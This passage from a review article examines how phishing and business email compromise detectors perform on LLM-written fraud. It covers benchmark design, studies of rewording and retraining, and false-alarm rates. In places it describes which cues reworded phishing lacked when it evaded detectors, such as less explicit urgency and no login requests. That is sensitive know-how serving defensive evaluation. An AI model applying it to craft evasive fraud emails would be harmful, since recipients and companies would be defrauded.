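A fair test needs four groups of messages: human-written fraud, generated fraud, human-written legitimate mail and generated legitimate mail. Many studies include only two or three of these, which can make a bad detector look good. The next table shows the share of each group that three hypothetical detectors flag.

| What the detector has learned to recognise | Human-written fraud | Generated fraud | Human-written legitimate mail | Generated legitimate mail |
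|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 90% | 88% | 1% | 1% |
| LLM writing | 2% | 95% | 2% | 95% |
| Careless writing | 85% | 10% | 20% | 1% |

Only the first detector is useful. A test that leaves out generated legitimate mail does not show that the second detector flags almost everything an honest employee writes with a chatbot. Most tests on the old archives leave out generated fraud, and in such a test the third detector appears to catch 85% of attacks. The third detector also flags a fifth of the emails that staff type themselves, but a test whose legitimate mail all came from an LLM would not show this.

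Leaving out human-written fraud causes a different problem. If a detector catches 40% of generated fraud, that is a poor result, but readers can't tell whether LLMs are the reason unless they know how much human-written fraud the same detector catches, which might also be 40%.

The threshold also has to stay where it was before the new messages arrived. A researcher who lowers it after seeing the generated fraud can recover the lost recall by flagging more legitimate mail, but a company still using the old threshold will keep missing that fraud. AUC can stay high even when recall falls, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every fraud scores 0.8, every legitimate email scores 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. If rewriting lowers the fraud scores to 0.4, recall falls from 100% to zero, but the AUC stays at 1 because the frauds still score higher than all the legitimate mail.

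Finally, the test should use the same source messages before and after rewriting. Two separate collections can differ in topic, length and age, and any of these could change the result. With matched messages, the researcher can see how rewriting changed the outcome for each one. For example, if a detector catches 900 of 1,000 frauds and 800 of the rewritten versions, it may have lost 130 and gained 30. The other 840 messages had the same outcome both times, so only the 160 that changed help show whether rewriting made detection harder or easier. If rewriting made no difference, about 80 would have changed in each direction.

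Researchers also have to check that each rewritten message still contains the original request. An LLM may soften the request until it disappears, and a detector that lets that message through hasn't made a mistake.

### Ten detectors without retraining

The benchmark in the 2026 revision of *SoK* comes closest to this design. Chen and colleagues ran ten detectors as released, without retraining, on public datasets from the previous three years, excluding any that the detectors' makers had reported using for training or validation. The test material included all four groups.

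Five detectors came from academic research: XGBoost, T5-Phishing, PiMRef, ScamLLM and SecureNet. The team calls the other five industrial, but none is the kind of commercial product that large companies usually buy. Rspamd and SpamAssassin are free filters that many mail servers run, SpamScanner is another open-source filter, and Email Agent and PhishingV3 are GitHub projects.

Not all ten detectors were built to detect fraud using older examples. ScamLLM was designed to screen the instructions people give to an LLM. T5-Phishing comes from *Lateral phishing with large language models* (2025) by Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, the later version of the study with the supervisor emails. It learned to recognise LLM rewording, so a poor score would be weak evidence about fraud detection. XGBoost, which shares its name with the decision-tree method it uses, comes from Opara, Modesti and Golightly's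 *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), a study of emails written by GPT-4o. The benchmark is best read as a test of how well released detectors transfer, whatever their age.

Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on generated content than on human-written content. SecureNet, which had the highest MCC on human-written content, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276. If a test set has equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate emails, a detector that classifies about 89% of each correctly has an MCC of 0.78, and one that classifies about 76% of each correctly has an MCC of 0.53.

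Email Agent was the exception, rising from 0.2174 to 0.2749. It performed poorly on both kinds of text, so the improvement is little reason to use it.

Chen and colleagues say that the overall difference does not show the effect of LLM authorship alone, because the datasets also differ in other ways. In the generated text, for example, phishing and legitimate messages had nearly the same persuasion scores, so any detector that relies on persuasive language would have more trouble telling them apart.

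MCC also depends on the proportion of messages that are fraudulent, so part of a fall like SecureNet's could come from a change in that proportion, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

Some of the ten detectors also normally use more than the text. PiMRef compares an email with stored knowledge about the organisation it claims to come from, and SpamAssassin uses the message headers. Chen and colleagues list the lack of production signals as a limitation. A low score in this benchmark doesn't mean that a mail server running SpamAssassin with its usual information about senders would do equally badly.

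### The same messages, rewritten in three ways

The team's two controlled tests avoid much of this problem. The first compared the three ways of rewording the same 1,600 phishing messages: freely by an LLM, mostly by replacing words with synonyms, and by fixed rules. Differences in subject matter therefore can't explain differences between the results.

The set of messages the detectors caught changed significantly with the procedure. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to the rewriting itself, and the study's design justifies that conclusion.

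Statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a change. With 1,600 matched messages, even a small change can be significant. If rewriting changed the outcome for 60 messages, 45 might be newly missed and 15 newly caught. That split would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but recall would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

The test also compared the three rewritten versions with one another, not with the originals. It shows that the method of rewriting matters, but not how much rewriting a message would help a criminal evade detection. A study that tested a detector against only one method, such as synonym replacement, could easily reach a conclusion that wouldn't hold for another method.

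### The same prompts, given to six models

The second controlled test compared phishing written by six generators (DeepSeek, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Ministral), using the same prompts and procedure for each. Detection rates changed significantly for every detector tested, but not in the same direction. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing DeepSeek wrote, while XGBoost caught 87.8%.

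SecureNet would miss 926 of every 1,000 such messages, although it was the best academic detector in the benchmark overall. Testing it only on human-written phishing, or on output from a model whose text is easier to detect, would not have revealed this weakness.

XGBoost's 87.8% recall on DeepSeek's phishing doesn't account for false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate emails, a detector with 7.4% recall and no false alarms has an MCC of 0.20. A detector with 87.8% recall would have the same MCC if it also flagged 72% of legitimate emails. The 72% is hypothetical, but a high false-alarm rate would explain how XGBoost could catch so much of DeepSeek's phishing and still rank below SecureNet overall.

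Authorship might also matter. XGBoost uses style to classify emails, and its makers developed it with emails from GPT-4o. If it partly learned what LLM prose looks like, it would flag much of the generated mail, both phishing and legitimate. SecureNet's failure is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues found that the six models differed most in how they told the reader what to do, and that several of these differences were still associated with detection after accounting for the model. The wording of the request is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it led to SecureNet's 7.4%.

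### Which cues the missed messages lacked

Chen and colleagues also examined what the missed messages had in common. Among generated phishing messages that SecureNet caught, they compared those that PhishingV3 also caught with those it missed. They did this for five generators, leaving out DeepSeek because the two groups were too unequal in size. They also compared the freely rewritten messages from the first controlled test that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed with the ones they caught.

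The table shows how much rarer each cue was among the missed messages, in percentage points.

| Cue | Phishing from five generators | Freely rewritten phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit urgency | 23.3–40.8 | 15.3–15.7 |
| Login or account | 17.3–34.1 | 35.8–38.2 |
| Request to submit information | 16.8–28.1 | 31.5–38.7 |
| Instruction to open a page | inconsistent | no significant difference |

A conversational tone made no significant difference in the first comparison. The detectors seem to have relied on a few standard elements of phishing, such as an account warning or a demand to confirm details, and they missed messages that expressed the same aim in other words.

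The freely rewritten messages that SecureNet missed contained fewer openly urgent words but scored higher for scarcity, the persuasion principle behind limited offers and deadlines. They probably still put pressure on the reader, but in a less obvious form. A detector looking for the word "urgent" would miss a deadline like the one in Dana's polished payroll request.

These associations may not be causal. A message without an account warning may also be shorter or use a different story, and either difference could be why a detector missed it.

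Still, this part of the benchmark matters most for BEC. A fake notice of a supplier's new bank details doesn't ask the clerk to log in or submit personal information, and a patient fraudster can leave out the urgency too. It would look much more like the messages the detectors missed than the ones they caught. A message that only asks "Are you at your desk?" contains none of the cues in the table. Detectors that rely on those cues would probably also be weak against BEC written by people.

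### Sixty-three emails and three webmail services

Commercial filters are harder to test because outsiders can't see how they work and can only send them messages. Opara and colleagues sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. According to Teesside University's summary of the study, Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%.

Yahoo did far better than the others on the phishing emails, but it also flagged as spam 58–66% of the legitimate emails that the team had generated, too many for an office to tolerate. Outlook let all the legitimate emails through. With equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, Yahoo's MCC would be between 0.29 and 0.36 and Outlook's about 0.14, neither of which is good.

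The study shows why tests should include legitimate generated mail. Without it, Yahoo would have appeared to have solved the problem. The team concludes that current filters prioritise avoiding false alarms over security, which fits Outlook but not Yahoo.

The test included no human-written emails for comparison. Yahoo may have flagged messages because of GPT-4o's style, or equally because the sender was unfamiliar, in which case it would have flagged human-written versions too. Gmail and Outlook may have let the phishing through because the account had no bad history. The filter result from TU Braunschweig had the same ambiguity. Sending human-written versions of the 63 emails from the same accounts would have separated the effect of the writing from that of the sender, with almost no extra work.

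The counts are also small. Outlook's 4% is two or three emails and Gmail's 14% is about nine, so Gmail's true rate for emails like these could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%. All three companies change their filters constantly, so the results may have changed since the study appeared in March 2025.

Opara and colleagues then trained their own detectors on 60 measures of style. The best was XGBoost, with 96% accuracy and an AUC of 0.99. Teesside describes the method as a way to read the "writing fingerprint" of AI and human text, which again suggests that the features may capture whether a person or an AI wrote a message, as well as whether it is fraudulent. Chen and colleagues later ran an XGBoost detector from this study in their benchmark, where it ranked below SecureNet.

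### Old classifiers that caught most generated phishing

In October 2025, by contrast, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues reported in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* that simple detectors trained on old mail performed well on text from LLMs. The best detector caught every generated email in the test.

The team trained its detectors on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014, taken from the online archive Millersmiles, and legitimate mail from Enron. They combined three kinds of features with five kinds of classifier. The first kind of feature was weighted counts of the 100 most significant terms. The other two were Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a list of numbers based on the words it appears near. The detector averages these lists over the whole email. The team trained every combination twice, once with basic text cleaning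 and once with spelling correction and the splitting of run-together words, which makes 30 detectors.

It then tested them on three sets of messages. The first came from the same period as the training data. The second contained 4,491 real phishing emails from 2015 onwards, along with later Enron mail. The third consisted of 88 generated phishing emails, 43 from GPT-4o and 45 from Llama 3. The table shows the recall of five of the detectors.

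| Detector | Phishing from the training period | Later real phishing | Generated phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression, basic cleaning | 88.9% | 70.1% | 67.0% |
| Word2Vec, support vector machine, basic cleaning | 98.5% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Word2Vec, neural network, spelling correction | 99.4% | 93.1% | 100% |
| Word2Vec, nearest neighbours, spelling correction | 97.4% | 66.2% | 46.6% |
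| GloVe, random forest, spelling correction | 96.2% | 79.7% | 97.7% |

Across the 30 detectors, recall on generated phishing ranged from 46.6% to 100%. Of these, 27 caught a larger share of the generated phishing than of the later real phishing, so ten years of ordinary change in what criminals wrote had lowered their recall more than the use of LLMs had.

This result may be less reassuring than it looks because of how the 88 emails were selected. The team generated about 300 and kept only those that passed a manual inspection, partly for realism. Many of the others were unconvincing imitations of phishing because the models' safeguards had interfered. Discarding these was reasonable, since a failed imitation isn't a fair test. But it probably also removed unusual messages and left the ones that most resembled what the researchers thought of as phishing, whereas a criminal would keep whatever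 got past the filter. The selected emails impersonated well-known American brands and contained misleading links, much like the phishing of 2005 to 2014.

The sample of 88 emails is also small, so even a detector that catches all of them could plausibly have a true miss rate of 3 or 4%.

The test included no generated legitimate mail, so the 100% could hide any number of false alarms. The results on later real mail suggest that it might hide a lot. For the neural network with Word2Vec and spelling correction, the published recall and precision imply the following false alarms:

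| Enron mail | Legitimate emails | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training period | 24,000 | about 21 | 0.09% |
| Later | 22,458 | about 1,240 | 5.5% |

The false-positive rate rose more than sixtyfold between two sets of Enron emails, one from 1997 to mid-2001 and the other from 2001 and 2002. In a company that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that would mean about 550 false alarms instead of nine. Nobody was using an LLM then, but Enron was collapsing, so its staff presumably had new things to write about, and that was apparently enough to cause the rise. A detector this sensitive to changes in what staff write about seems unlikely to keep its false-positive rate low when half the office starts writing with a chatbot.

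Kulal and colleagues say that spelling correction helped detect generated phishing in most cases. It raised recall for nine of the fifteen combinations and lowered it for the other six. For nearest neighbours with Word2Vec, it halved recall, from 93.2% to 46.6%. LLMs rarely misspell words, so their emails contain little to correct. Spelling correction is more useful against criminals who deliberately misspell words, such as "acc0unt".

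### A new corpus with lower scores

Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic than Kulal and colleagues, concluding in *E-PhishGen* that phishing detection is still an open problem. They used their framework to build E-PhishLLM, a corpus of 16,616 emails in three languages, and checked the quality of the emails in a study with 30 people. A range of detectors performed much worse on this corpus than on existing benchmarks.

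This corpus includes legitimate emails written by an LLM, which the set of 88 emails lacked. A detector can't do well on it by treating LLM writing as a sign of fraud, because an LLM wrote every email. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between the two studies' results.

The new corpus differs from older benchmarks in more than LLM authorship. Its emails are newer, cover other subjects and come in three languages, while the traditional archives are mostly English. A detector that had learned mainly English phrases would do badly on an email in another language, whether a person or a model wrote it. The lower scores on the new corpus are therefore good evidence that the old benchmarks are too easy, but weaker evidence that LLM authorship makes the new corpus hard.

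### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The next table shows which groups each of them included.

| Test | Human-written fraud | Generated fraud | Human-written legitimate mail | Generated legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK*, overall benchmark | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Opara and colleagues, webmail filters | no | yes | no | yes |
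| Kulal and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pajola and colleagues, E-PhishLLM | in older benchmarks | yes | in older benchmarks | yes |

Kulal and colleagues report only recall, and a detector can always get high recall by flagging too many emails. SoK's overall comparison uses MCC, which also penalises false alarms. If the 30 old classifiers had also been tested on a few thousand legitimate generated work emails, their scores might well have fallen, as those of the nine detectors did.

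The generated messages differed just as much. An LLM can write a typical fake bank warning, which a detector trained on such warnings will catch. It can also rewrite that warning without mentioning an account or openly pressing the reader to act quickly, and the detector may miss this version. Both count as "generated phishing", so a single detection rate for that category means very little without knowing which model wrote the messages and what procedure was used.

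Results vary widely even for a single filter, SpamAssassin. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (2024), Josten and Weis reported that up to 73.7% of LLM-modified spam got past it, based on 137 messages. In their larger set, the figure was 9.4%. People still quote the higher figure without the lower one. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), SpamAssassin's accuracy fell from 95.83% on the original emails to 86.50% at worst on reworded ones.

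Old training data is mostly a problem for detectors trained on nothing else. A general-purpose LLM is trained on far more than a few archives of old fraud, and it can assess what an email asks for without any training on phishing examples. Heiding and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing emails in their test with no false alarms. Their emails were different, so this doesn't prove that an LLM would beat SecureNet on DeepSeek's messages.

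The controlled tests deserve the most weight. They indicate that a detector that scores well on old fraud, or on one model's output, may not recognise fraud written by another model. Chen and colleagues explicitly reject the stronger claim that generated phishing is always harder to detect, and the tests don't support it.

### BEC and the newest models

None of these tests measured BEC. The emails in the October 2025 study posed as consumer brands and relied on links, and the 63 sent to the webmail services were general phishing. SoK's benchmark doesn't report BEC separately from other phishing. Detectors probably transfer badly between models for BEC too, because the problem concerns how detectors learn and has little to do with the type of fraud. The detection rates probably don't apply to BEC, since a fake bank alert and a request to change a supplier's account share so little vocabulary.

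Most of the language models used to generate the test text are now old. The October 2025 study used GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the webmail test used GPT-4o. The newest model named in any of the tests is GPT-5.4, in SoK, and no test covers a model released since mid-2026.

Nobody can confidently predict how newer models would change the results. They write more naturally and follow instructions better, which should help a criminal who wants to avoid stock phrases. But a better model asked for an ordinary phishing email may produce a more typical one, which the older classifiers detected well. Detection rates varied widely across emails from six models given the same prompts, so the results for GPT-5.4 are a poor guide to its successors.

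A company could run a useful test for BEC with just a few hundred requests for payments and account changes, some fraudulent and some genuine. It would have several current models rewrite both kinds, then run the originals and the rewrites through its filter at the existing threshold. This would show how many more frauds get through and how many honest suppliers the filter now blocks. The company would have to write or collect the messages itself, because Chen and colleagues have withheld the phishing messages from their two controlled tests in case criminals misuse them.

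## Whether retraining on synthetic fraud helps

Retraining a detector on generated phishing usually improves its results on generated phishing, at least when the same models wrote the training and test messages. There is much less evidence that it helps with messages from models that weren't used to create its training data. None of the studies below tested whether adding generated mail improves detection of real fraud that arrives later. Training on generated mail alone can do harm, and in one test it left a detector catching only half of real phishing. Only one of the studies concerns BEC, and an LLM wrote all the fraudulent messages in it. The others cover phishing or spam in general.

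### Four different tests

A claim that retraining on synthetic fraud works can rest on any of four tests. The easiest to pass uses messages from the same generator for training and testing, so a detector can succeed by recognising patterns specific to that generator. Testing on messages from a different generator removes this advantage. This matters because detection rates in *SoK*'s controlled tests changed sharply when only the generator changed.

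In a third test, the detector trains on synthetic mail and then classifies human-written fraud, which shows how well synthetic fraud substitutes for real fraud. In the fourth, which is closest to what a company needs, the detector trains on a mixture of real and generated mail and then classifies real mail from a later period.

Several studies fit none of these because researchers trained their detectors only on existing archives. They include *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025). Both are still useful because they show what happens when researchers change the variety of the training mail or the way a detector is trained on it.

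| Test | Trained on | Tested on | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator | Generated mail | New mail from the same models | Adjei and Ayivor; Winokur and colleagues; *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*; possibly *Next-Generation Phishing* |
| Different generator | Generated mail | Mail from a model absent from training | *SoK*, for its XGBoost detector; possibly part of *Next-Generation Phishing* |
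| Synthetic to real | Generated mail | Human-written mail | *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* |
| Mixture to later real mail | Real and generated mail | Real mail from a later period | None of these |
| Outside the four | Archives only | Generated mail | Kulal and colleagues; Pajola and colleagues; *SoK*, for its older filters |
| Outside the four | Archives only | Other archived mail | Bobe and colleagues; *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* |

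### What retraining recovered in 2024

Khalifa Afane and colleagues ran the earliest of these retraining tests in *Next-Generation Phishing*. They had GPT-4o reword 600 phishing emails from the Nazario archive twice, once from instructions alone and once with three worked examples to imitate. They ran the originals and both new versions through three existing filters and three simple classifiers trained on old mail. They left the 600 legitimate emails in the test unchanged.

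| Detector | Original phishing caught | Reworded from instructions | Reworded with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% |
| Support vector machine | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.2% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% |

These percentages are calculated from the published counts. The paper's "recall" column gives the share of delivered mail that is legitimate, which makes the worst results look better. For the support vector machine's last test, it gives 75.2% instead of 70.2%.

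Gmail missed 11 of the 600 original emails and 117 of the versions reworded with examples. The examples made less difference in a second test, which used 400 "Nigerian" letters. Proofpoint's detection rate fell only from 99.8% to 94.0%, while the support vector machine's fell from 97.5% to 79.5%. GPT-4, used as a detector, also did worse on the reworded letters, catching 399 of the originals but 365 of those reworded with examples.

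Afane and colleagues built a collection of 5,000 emails in two versions, one with rewordings by GPT-4 and the other with rewordings by Llama 3, both including traditional phishing. After training on this material, the support vector machine caught 94.4% of a set of reworded phishing emails. Afane and colleagues report this as a 12.86% increase, so it caught about 82% before retraining if the increase is in percentage points, or about 84% if it is relative. Logistic regression and Naive Bayes gained 10.9% and 10.4% on average.

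Retraining therefore seems to have recovered about as much performance as rewording had removed. The 94.4% is slightly above the support vector machine's 92.5% on original phishing, though the test sets differ.

But the retraining test contained only phishing emails, so it couldn't measure whether the gain came with more false alarms. Afane and colleagues also conclude that the retrained detectors are better against traditional phishing, but the test didn't include any.

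The team doesn't state which model wrote the test emails. If it was GPT-4o again, training on GPT-4's rewordings meant testing on emails from a closely related model, while training on Llama 3's meant testing on emails from an unrelated one. An average over the two would hide any difference between them. The rewordings in training and testing were also all written to get past filters in similar ways, so the detectors may have learned to recognise that kind of rewriting and might miss emails from a criminal who asked for something different.

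### From synthetic mail to real mail

In this group, only Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard trained a detector on synthetic emails and tested it on real ones, in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*. They combined five public or research email archives, two of which include phishing collected up to 2024. They also used services from OpenAI and DeepSeek to generate 41,333 phishing emails and 6,242 legitimate ones, many of them paraphrases of archived emails.

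The researchers did not use most of this generated mail in their experiments. They removed near-duplicates, and each test on a single source used 13,692 emails in total. They also had an LLM score the generated phishing emails for signs such as urgency and suspicious links, and removed those with low scores. That probably removed failed attempts, but it may also have removed the subtle emails that would be hardest to detect.

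Their detectors were LSTMs, neural networks that process a text word by word while keeping a memory of the earlier words. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, also processes the text backwards. The final and best version was trained by distillation, in which a small "student" network learns partly from the correct labels and partly by matching the probabilities produced by a larger "teacher". The teacher was MobileBERT, a compact language model more than five times the student's size.

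The paper gives precision and recall but no false-positive rates. They follow from the published scores:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{\text{number of frauds}}{\text{number of legitimate emails}}$$

The scores also imply that about 46% of the test emails were phishing. When the distilled detector was trained on real emails and tested on generated ones, it had 98.3% recall and 82.3% precision. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 0.983 × (0.177 / 0.823) × (0.46 / 0.54), or 18%.

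| Trained on | Tested on | BiLSTM: recall | BiLSTM: false-positive rate | Distilled: recall | Distilled: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 89% | 9% | 97% | 2% |
| Generated | Generated | 88% | 7% | 96% | 4% |
| Real | Generated | 97% | 39% | 98% | 18% |
| Generated | Real | 51% | 4% | 98% | 17% |
| Both | Both | 90% | 6% | 95% | 2% |

The plain BiLSTM caught 51% of real phishing when trained only on generated mail, compared with 89% when trained on real mail. Eskandarian and colleagues conclude that synthetic data alone can't capture the full variability of real attacks.

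This loss would matter for BEC even if LLMs wrote a fair amount of it. Suppose the BiLSTM's rates applied to BEC and LLMs wrote 14% of it, Hao and colleagues' minimum estimate. The detector trained on generated mail would then catch about 56% of all BEC (0.14 × 88% + 0.86 × 51%), compared with about 90% for the one trained on real mail.

More surprisingly, detectors trained on real mail caught slightly more generated phishing than detectors trained on generated mail did. But their false alarm rate rose from 9% to 39% for the BiLSTM and from 2% to 18% for the distilled version. Rewording the phishing can't cause false alarms on legitimate mail, so the legitimate mail must have differed too, presumably because an LLM had written much of it.

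Retraining on generated mail therefore helped here mainly by reducing false alarms. The detector needed examples of legitimate mail written by an LLM at least as much as it needed more fraud. Adding only generated phishing, with all the legitimate examples still written by people, could make the problem worse through the authorship shortcut. If a company received 10,000 legitimate emails a day and an LLM had written all of them, a false-positive rate of 18% would produce 1,800 false alarms. If an LLM had written 30% of them and the detector kept its 2% rate on the rest, there would be about 680.

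The distilled detector's result on real mail is harder to explain. After training on generated mail, it missed almost no phishing but flagged 17% of legitimate emails, the opposite fault from the BiLSTM's. This may be because its teacher, MobileBERT, had already learned from real phishing and passed that knowledge on, in which case the test wouldn't be purely synthetic-to-real. The published figures for MobileBERT also look doubtful. Its four scores in one cross-test match those in the other to two decimal places, so one row may be a copying error.

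Larger language models performed better. Five of them, including ModernBERT and a small DeepSeek model, classified 90–94% of real emails correctly after training on generated mail, compared with about 99% after training on real mail.

### Mixtures and unseen generators

Training on both real and generated mail gave the most balanced results. The distilled detector trained this way was 97.0% accurate on a mixed test set. Two separate versions, one trained and tested on real mail and the other on generated mail, averaged 96.7%. A single detector can apparently handle both without an obvious loss of accuracy.

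But the mixed detector had twice as many emails to learn from, and adding more real mail instead might have helped just as much. Eskandarian and colleagues don't report its results on real and generated mail separately, so a small drop in recall on human-written phishing might not show in the total. Many generated emails paraphrased archived ones, so an original could be in the training set and its paraphrase in the test set. Removing near-duplicates would reduce this leakage but might miss thorough rewordings.

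The main limitation is that the mixed test used the same archives and generators as the training. A fairer test would train one detector on old mail plus generated mail, and another on old mail plus an equal number of extra real messages. It would then compare them at the same false-positive rate on fraud and ordinary mail from the following months.

The evidence on unseen generators is just as limited. The clearest example is the XGBoost detector in *SoK*, which its makers developed with emails from GPT-4o. Its high recall on DeepSeek's phishing may only mean that it flags a lot of mail. Eskandarian and colleagues could have run a more direct test by training on the emails they already had from OpenAI's models and testing on those from DeepSeek's.

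### More variety without generated mail

Adding more old email archives to the training data is not a good substitute for adding generated examples. Pajola and colleagues trained six detectors on eight email datasets combined and tested them on the English part of E-PhishLLM, their corpus of emails generated by GPT-4o-mini. None got an F1 above 0.75, which is a weak result because flagging all 11,502 emails would have given 0.69.

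General-purpose LLMs with no phishing training did much better. Twelve of the fourteen the team tried scored at least 0.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 0.95. The team suggests using its framework to generate training data for detectors, but used E-PhishLLM only for testing, so the study doesn't show whether such training would help.

Detectors trained on more varied mail also did worse on new messages from the datasets they had learned from. The next table shows this by comparing detectors trained on one dataset with detectors trained on seven.

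| Detector | Average F1, one dataset | Average F1, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| DistilBERT | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Pajola and colleagues regard this as a trade-off for detectors that generalise better. But their eight datasets included two versions each of Enron and Ling-Spam. A detector tested on one Enron version was still trained on the other, so its good result is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar mail.

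How much varied training data helps may also depend on the model. Bobe and colleagues, at a US Navy research centre, fine-tuned three freely available LLMs (trained them further on a specific task). They trained a specialist version of each model only on an Enron collection that includes spam, and a generalist version on that collection, SpamAssassin and about 18,600 newer emails.

| Model | F1 before training, combined test | Specialist's F1, Enron test | Generalist's F1, combined test |
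|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The team concludes that Gemma benefits greatly from varied training data and that Llama can't integrate it. Gemma's improvement on the combined test, from 0.50 to 0.91, is impressive. But Llama's apparent decline from 0.78 to 0.66 doesn't show that varied data hurt it, because the two scores come from different tests and the combined one may be harder. On the combined test, training on varied data raised Llama's score slightly.

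These scores don't measure performance outside the training domain either, because the generalists were trained on all three sources in their test. The team's inspection of individual errors is more informative. Gemma associated a formal, professional style with legitimate mail, and this sometimes outweighed obvious signs of spam. For example, it classified a promotional security newsletter as legitimate because of words such as "Security" and "Industry News". The researchers examined only a few such cases by hand, but a detector with this bias would be a poor choice against BEC, since a polished request from a false supplier is written in the same style.

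Bobe and colleagues also trained the generalists to list warning signs before giving a verdict, a method called chain-of-thought. All three models were less accurate with this training than without it. Llama's F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.73, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 57%. Mistral's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in their table, although they say that only Mistral clearly benefited.

Training with explanations had looked more promising in *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models*. Small LLMs trained on emails from either SpamAssassin or the 2008 CEAS archive, with explanations as well as labels, did better than traditional classifiers on Enron and Ling-Spam. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an LLM trained with explanations can beat a support vector machine and still do worse than the same LLM trained on labels alone.

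Labelling errors in the archives complicate all such comparisons. Bobe and colleagues found that a typical "Nigerian" letter was labelled legitimate in SpamAssassin, so a detector that recognised the scam was marked wrong. They then used Gemma to look for more mistakes, and its high-confidence classifications contradicted 18% of the labels across the three sources. The team acknowledges that many of these contradictions may be Gemma's own mistakes. In its earlier test, Gemma's classifications had differed from only 9% of the labels. If generated variants inherit a wrong label, each mislabelled original could produce several mislabelled training examples.

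### A BEC comparison with a single generator

In the BEC study, Adjei and Ayivor compared DistilBERT, a transformer (the type of neural network behind LLMs), with a CatBoost detector that used psycholinguistic style features. GPT-4 wrote all the fraud used for training and testing, so the study did not test either detector on real BEC or on fraud from another model.

| Detector | F1 | Average time per email | Hardware |
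|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.9981 | 7.403 ms | Graphics processor |
| Character sequences, support vector machine | 0.9975 | 3.663 ms | Ordinary processor |
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.9968 | 0.067 ms | Ordinary processor |
| Style features, CatBoost | 0.9382 | 0.855 ms | Ordinary processor |

DistilBERT clearly beat CatBoost, but a simple word-count model did almost as well. If DistilBERT and the word-count model both relied on the authorship shortcut, DistilBERT's lead over CatBoost is weak evidence that it is better at detecting BEC. CatBoost also stopped improving after about 2,000 training examples, which suggests that more emails from the same generator added little.

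That shortcut wasn't available in NEST-Phish, the corpus of matched pairs from Winokur and colleagues. Logistic regression on the text alone caught 55% of the phishing there, compared with 99.6% of the fraud in the BEC test. The NEST-Phish model also had far fewer training examples, which probably explains part of the gap.

Adjei and Ayivor say a set of 1,000 modern business emails partly makes up for the age of the Enron emails, but their results tables give no scores for the modern set.

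They favour CatBoost mainly for its speed, but they seem to have miscalculated how much processing time DistilBERT would need. They estimate that a company handling 100,000 emails an hour would need about 205 hours of graphics processor time a year to run it. At 7.403 milliseconds per email, each hour's mail would take about 12 minutes to process, or roughly 1,800 hours a year if mail arrives at that rate around the clock. At the prices they assume, this would cost about $1,300 to $2,600. That is still only around 2% of the average reported BEC loss, so speed is a weak reason to choose the less accurate detector.

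## Detection that relies less on wording

Rewording an email doesn't change the sender's address, the history between sender and recipient, or the need to get money to a particular account. Detectors that check these things are harder to defeat with an LLM than detectors that have learned the vocabulary of old fraud. But most of them are much less useful when a criminal writes from a real contact's mailbox. The best protection then is to confirm the payment outside email. Only one of the detectors below, from Cisco, targets BEC specifically. The evidence on the others comes from phishing, mostly spear phishing.

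### Questions about intent

One alternative to counting words is to ask an LLM what an email is meant to do. *Prompted Contextual Vectors for Spear-Phishing Detection* (Nahmias, Engelberg and colleagues, 2024) uses seven questions. Three are about persuasion (urgency, flattery and threats), and two are about links. The other two are whether the email looks like marketing and whether it addresses the recipient by name with suspiciously specific details.

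GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro each answer every question with a probability, which turns an email into 21 numbers. A simple classifier then finds the five training emails with the most similar numbers and gives the new email the label that most of them have.

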